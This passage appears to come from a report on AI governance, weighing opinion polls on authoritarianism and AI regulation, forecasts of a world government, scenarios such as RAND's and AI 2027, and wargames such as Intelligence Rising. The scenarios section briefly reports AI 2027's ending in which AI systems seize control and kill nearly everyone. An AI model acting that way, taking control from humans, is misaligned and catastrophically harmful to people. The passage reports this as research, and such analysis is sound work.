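The first figure is misleading without an explanation. Forethought's *Thoughts on AGI and world government* lists 22 countries in a footnote, all of which appear in a 2023 Pew Research Center survey that also covered Australia and the United States. Pew's *Who likes authoritarianism, and how do they want to change their government?* (2024) gives a median of 31 per cent for the 24 countries, with results ranging from 8 per cent in Sweden to 85 per cent in India. The 64 per cent figure does not appear in it.

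Forethought may have weighted the countries by population. India has roughly two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so its 85 per cent alone would add about 35 points to a weighted average. Weighting by population would be a sensible way to imagine a world election with one vote per person. But readers could easily mistake 64 per cent for the result in a typical country, which was less than half as high. Forethought's 31 per cent is for eight chosen countries, including the United States, Japan and Germany, and it matches Pew's median only by coincidence.

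Pew counted anyone who said that military rule, rule by a leader who can make decisions without interference from parliament or the courts, or both would be a good way to govern their country. According to VOA, median support for military rule alone was 15 per cent. People who approve of a system on a list may not want to replace democracy with it. When Pew asked people to say in their own words how to improve their democracy, almost nobody suggested abolishing it, and the share reached 1 per cent only in Greece, Israel and Spain.

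The survey therefore gives some support to Somin's fear that a world democracy would be unstable, mostly because of results from a few very large countries. It also gives less reason for confidence in the likely members of a democratic coalition than Forethought's comparison implies. In the United States, 38 per cent of people under 30 approved of at least one of the two systems, compared with 26 per cent of those aged 65 and over.

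### What Americans would accept for AI

Surveys about AI itself are more relevant, but the most detailed recent ones cover only the United States. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 American adults in March and April 2025 about whom they would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI systems. The choices were a foreign government, a multinational partnership, a public-private partnership, private firms, the US government, no oversight, or none of the above.

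"None of the above" was the most popular answer. Among people who chose another option, more than half picked the multinational or the public-private partnership. This is surprising, because 72 per cent of the same respondents rated the importance of American leadership in AI at 6 or more out of 10, and the same share rated their concern about Chinese leadership that highly. Many Americans seem to want their country to lead in AI and also to share control of the technology.

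In Sargent and colleagues' statistical model, each extra point that people gave to the importance of monitoring AI was associated with about 1.23 times the odds of choosing a multinational partnership over "none of the above". Someone who rated monitoring at 10 had about 2.3 times the odds of someone who rated it at 6. Concern about China had no clear association with support for a multinational partnership, but people who were more concerned about China were more likely to choose the US government or private firms. If these concerns influence people's choices, an AI accident might increase support for international control, and a Chinese breakthrough might increase support for national control.

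The question was about who should run the systems, so it applies better to a joint project than to an inspectorate. It also didn't list the countries in the partnership. An American who had Britain and Japan in mind might object strongly to a partnership with China.

Campaign groups have found support for both international bodies and strict limits. In an October 2025 survey by the Future of Life Institute, *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe. Respondents most often chose international scientific organisations to decide AI's course, with national agencies a close second. A scientific organisation sounds more neutral than an authority with inspectors and sanctions, so we cannot infer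 from this how many people would support such an authority.

Support for a policy can depend heavily on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* describes a June 2026 survey in which 1,007 likely voters had to choose between pairs of policies. When the alternative to a ban on more powerful systems was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose the standards. Campaigners using this survey could truthfully put support for a ban at either 21 per cent or three times that.

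Polls after the break-ins of 2026 found widespread worry about AI, but more support for slowing its development than for stopping it. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73 per cent of Americans at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In October, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) described a poll in which about eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the American government to keep AI under human control. A little under half said the same about competing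 with China.

These results are hard to reconcile with President Trump's argument that new guardrails would help China. But they mostly concern what the American government and American companies should do, so a country that followed its voters exactly might regulate AI strictly and never join an international body.

Most people also answer such questions without having thought much about them. To correct for this, the University of Maryland briefed 1,202 adults in the summer of 2025 and showed them arguments on both sides before asking their views. One proposal would require tests before companies could use AI for important decisions, such as who gets a loan. The most convincing objection was that federal officials would gain too much power over AI. According to the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 69 per cent found this at least somewhat convincing.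 Even so, 79 per cent favoured the proposal. Majorities in both parties also supported an international treaty to ban lethal autonomous weapons, according to the University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

### Putting numbers on the future

Opinion surveys are a poor substitute for forecasts, because an institution may never be created despite public support or may be imposed by force without it. But the outcomes at issue are very hard to forecast.

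In 2015 the Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish organisation, published a list of 12 risks to human civilisation. One was bad global governance in the future, which included governments that fail to solve problems they could solve and governments that actively cause harm, for example by building a global totalitarian state. The report put the chance that AI would end civilisation within a century at between 0 and 10 per cent, but gave no estimate for bad governance.

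Caplan put the probability of a lasting totalitarian world government within a thousand years at 5 per cent, but this figure is hard to apply to AI. If the risk is spread evenly, it is about 0.5 per cent per century. If advanced AI will settle by 2100 whether such a government arises, nearly all of the 5 per cent falls in this century. The forecast is therefore compatible with a tenfold difference in the danger to people alive today. Forethought called an intelligence explosion "fairly likely" and thought that a resulting world government was worth taking seriously, but it gave no probability for either.

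A forecast of an AI treaty depends on what counts as one. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, is legally binding on countries that ratify it. It concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and exempts national security. Someone who gives a 95 per cent chance to "a binding AI treaty" might have in mind this sort of agreement, which would not change current arrangements much. The same person could consistently give a 2 per cent chance to a treaty that would change them a lot by limiting training and letting inspectors into American and Chinese data centres.

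Forecasters also have no track record on such questions. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked subject experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate records on ordinary political and economic questions, to debate long-term risks for several months. The groups still disagreed afterwards. The experts' median chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent, and the superforecasters' was 0.38 per cent. The superforecasters' past success is only limited evidence that they are right. They gave a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that standard in July 2025.

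It would also take a long time to learn which forecasters to trust. Suppose one forecaster gives a central authority over AI a 1 per cent chance of existing by 2035, and another gives it 10 per cent. If none exists by then, the result favours the first forecaster by only 1.1 to 1, because the first gave that outcome a 99 per cent chance and the second gave it 90 per cent. It would take about 24 independent results of this kind to favour the first by ten to one, but we can observe only one.

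### Scenarios

Scenario writers avoid some of these problems by describing what could happen without having to say how likely it is. *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, written by Pavel, Ke and colleagues for RAND, an American research organisation, describes eight futures. A key difference between them is how centralised AGI development becomes. RAND's summary, which geopolitic.ro (2025) reproduced, highlights three of the eight.

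In "The New '90s", AI development is centralised and strengthens the United States, while others trail behind. In "Cold War 2", it is decentralised and strengthens America's rivals, especially China. In "The Corked Bottle", a large AI malfunction leads several actors to halt development.

States remain the main actors in all three futures. The first resembles the decade after the Soviet collapse, when the United States had no equal but did not govern other countries. It is much milder than the world government that Forethought suggested a leading project might become. The third is the most relevant to catastrophe, because a disaster leads to restraint without anyone conquering the others. But the disaster leads to a halt because the scenario was written that way, and a different writer could have the same malfunction start a war.

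*AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published in 2025, shows how much a scenario's outcome depends on its writers' assumptions. They expected AI to improve itself very quickly, and neither of their two endings leaves current arrangements in place. In one, AI systems take control and kill nearly everyone. In the other, developers slow down and solve the alignment problem, and a small American committee controls the most powerful systems. Countries eventually join a federal world government that carries the United Nations' name but that the United States plainly controls. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject both endings because they expect change to take decades.

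Scenarios are most useful to people who have to prepare for more than one future. *AI National Security Scenarios*, from a workshop at the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, concluded that governments must prepare for a full range of outcomes, including superintelligence within five years. A government can do this without knowing how likely each outcome is, for instance by deciding in advance who may order a data centre to shut down.

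### Games

Mathematical models of an AI race use explicit rules and payoffs instead of a writer's story. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) modelled the race as a series of games and worked out each side's best moves. When he added accumulating dangers, such as misuse, loss of control and the spread of the technology, he found that they could create conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

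The risk of disaster could add up as more countries acquire AGI. As an invented example, suppose each country that has AGI creates a 2 per cent chance of a worldwide disaster every year. The risk over ten years is then about 18 per cent with one such country and about 64 per cent with five. Even rivals might agree to keep the number of such countries small, although each would prefer to be one of them. The model can show what governments would do if they saw the dangers this way, but it has no human players, so it can't show whether they would see them this way.

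Intelligence Rising is probably the best-known long-running tabletop exercise about AI. Teams of people play governments and AI companies, responding to one another as the technology advances. In 2024 its facilitators published an account of 43 games played over four years. International agreements and the difficulty of making them hold were recurring themes. Cybersecurity was often critical, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game. The facilitators concluded that AI races were destabilising and that cooperation was crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

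The fragile agreements match the history of arms control, but they are not independent confirmation of it. The people who design and run such games have usually read that history, and they decide how fast AI improves and what happens when a team cheats. The players are often specialists in AI or policy, and they don't have to win an election afterwards or justify foreign inspections of military laboratories to generals. A player can also seize power or start a war out of curiosity, without harming anyone.

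The facilitators described patterns they had seen but did not report how often games ended in cooperation, a seizure of power or war. Even a count would have been only a rough guide. If 20 of the 43 games had ended in cooperation, the underlying rate for games of that kind could be anywhere from about 32 to 61 per cent, using the usual margin of error, and the rate for real governments could lie outside that range.

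Researchers might learn more from games if they ran them as experiments, as Ghassim and Pauli did with their survey. They could give every group the same AI disaster but assign different treaties at random. Some treaties might keep emergency controls in place until a council agrees to lift them, while others might let the controls expire unless the council renews them. Researchers could then attribute differences in how long the controls lasted to the rules rather than to who played. But to reliably detect the difference between a rule that leads players to give up their powers 70 per cent of the time and one that does so 50 per cent of the time, they would need to run roughly 90 games with each rule, and Intelligence Rising took four years to reach 43 games.
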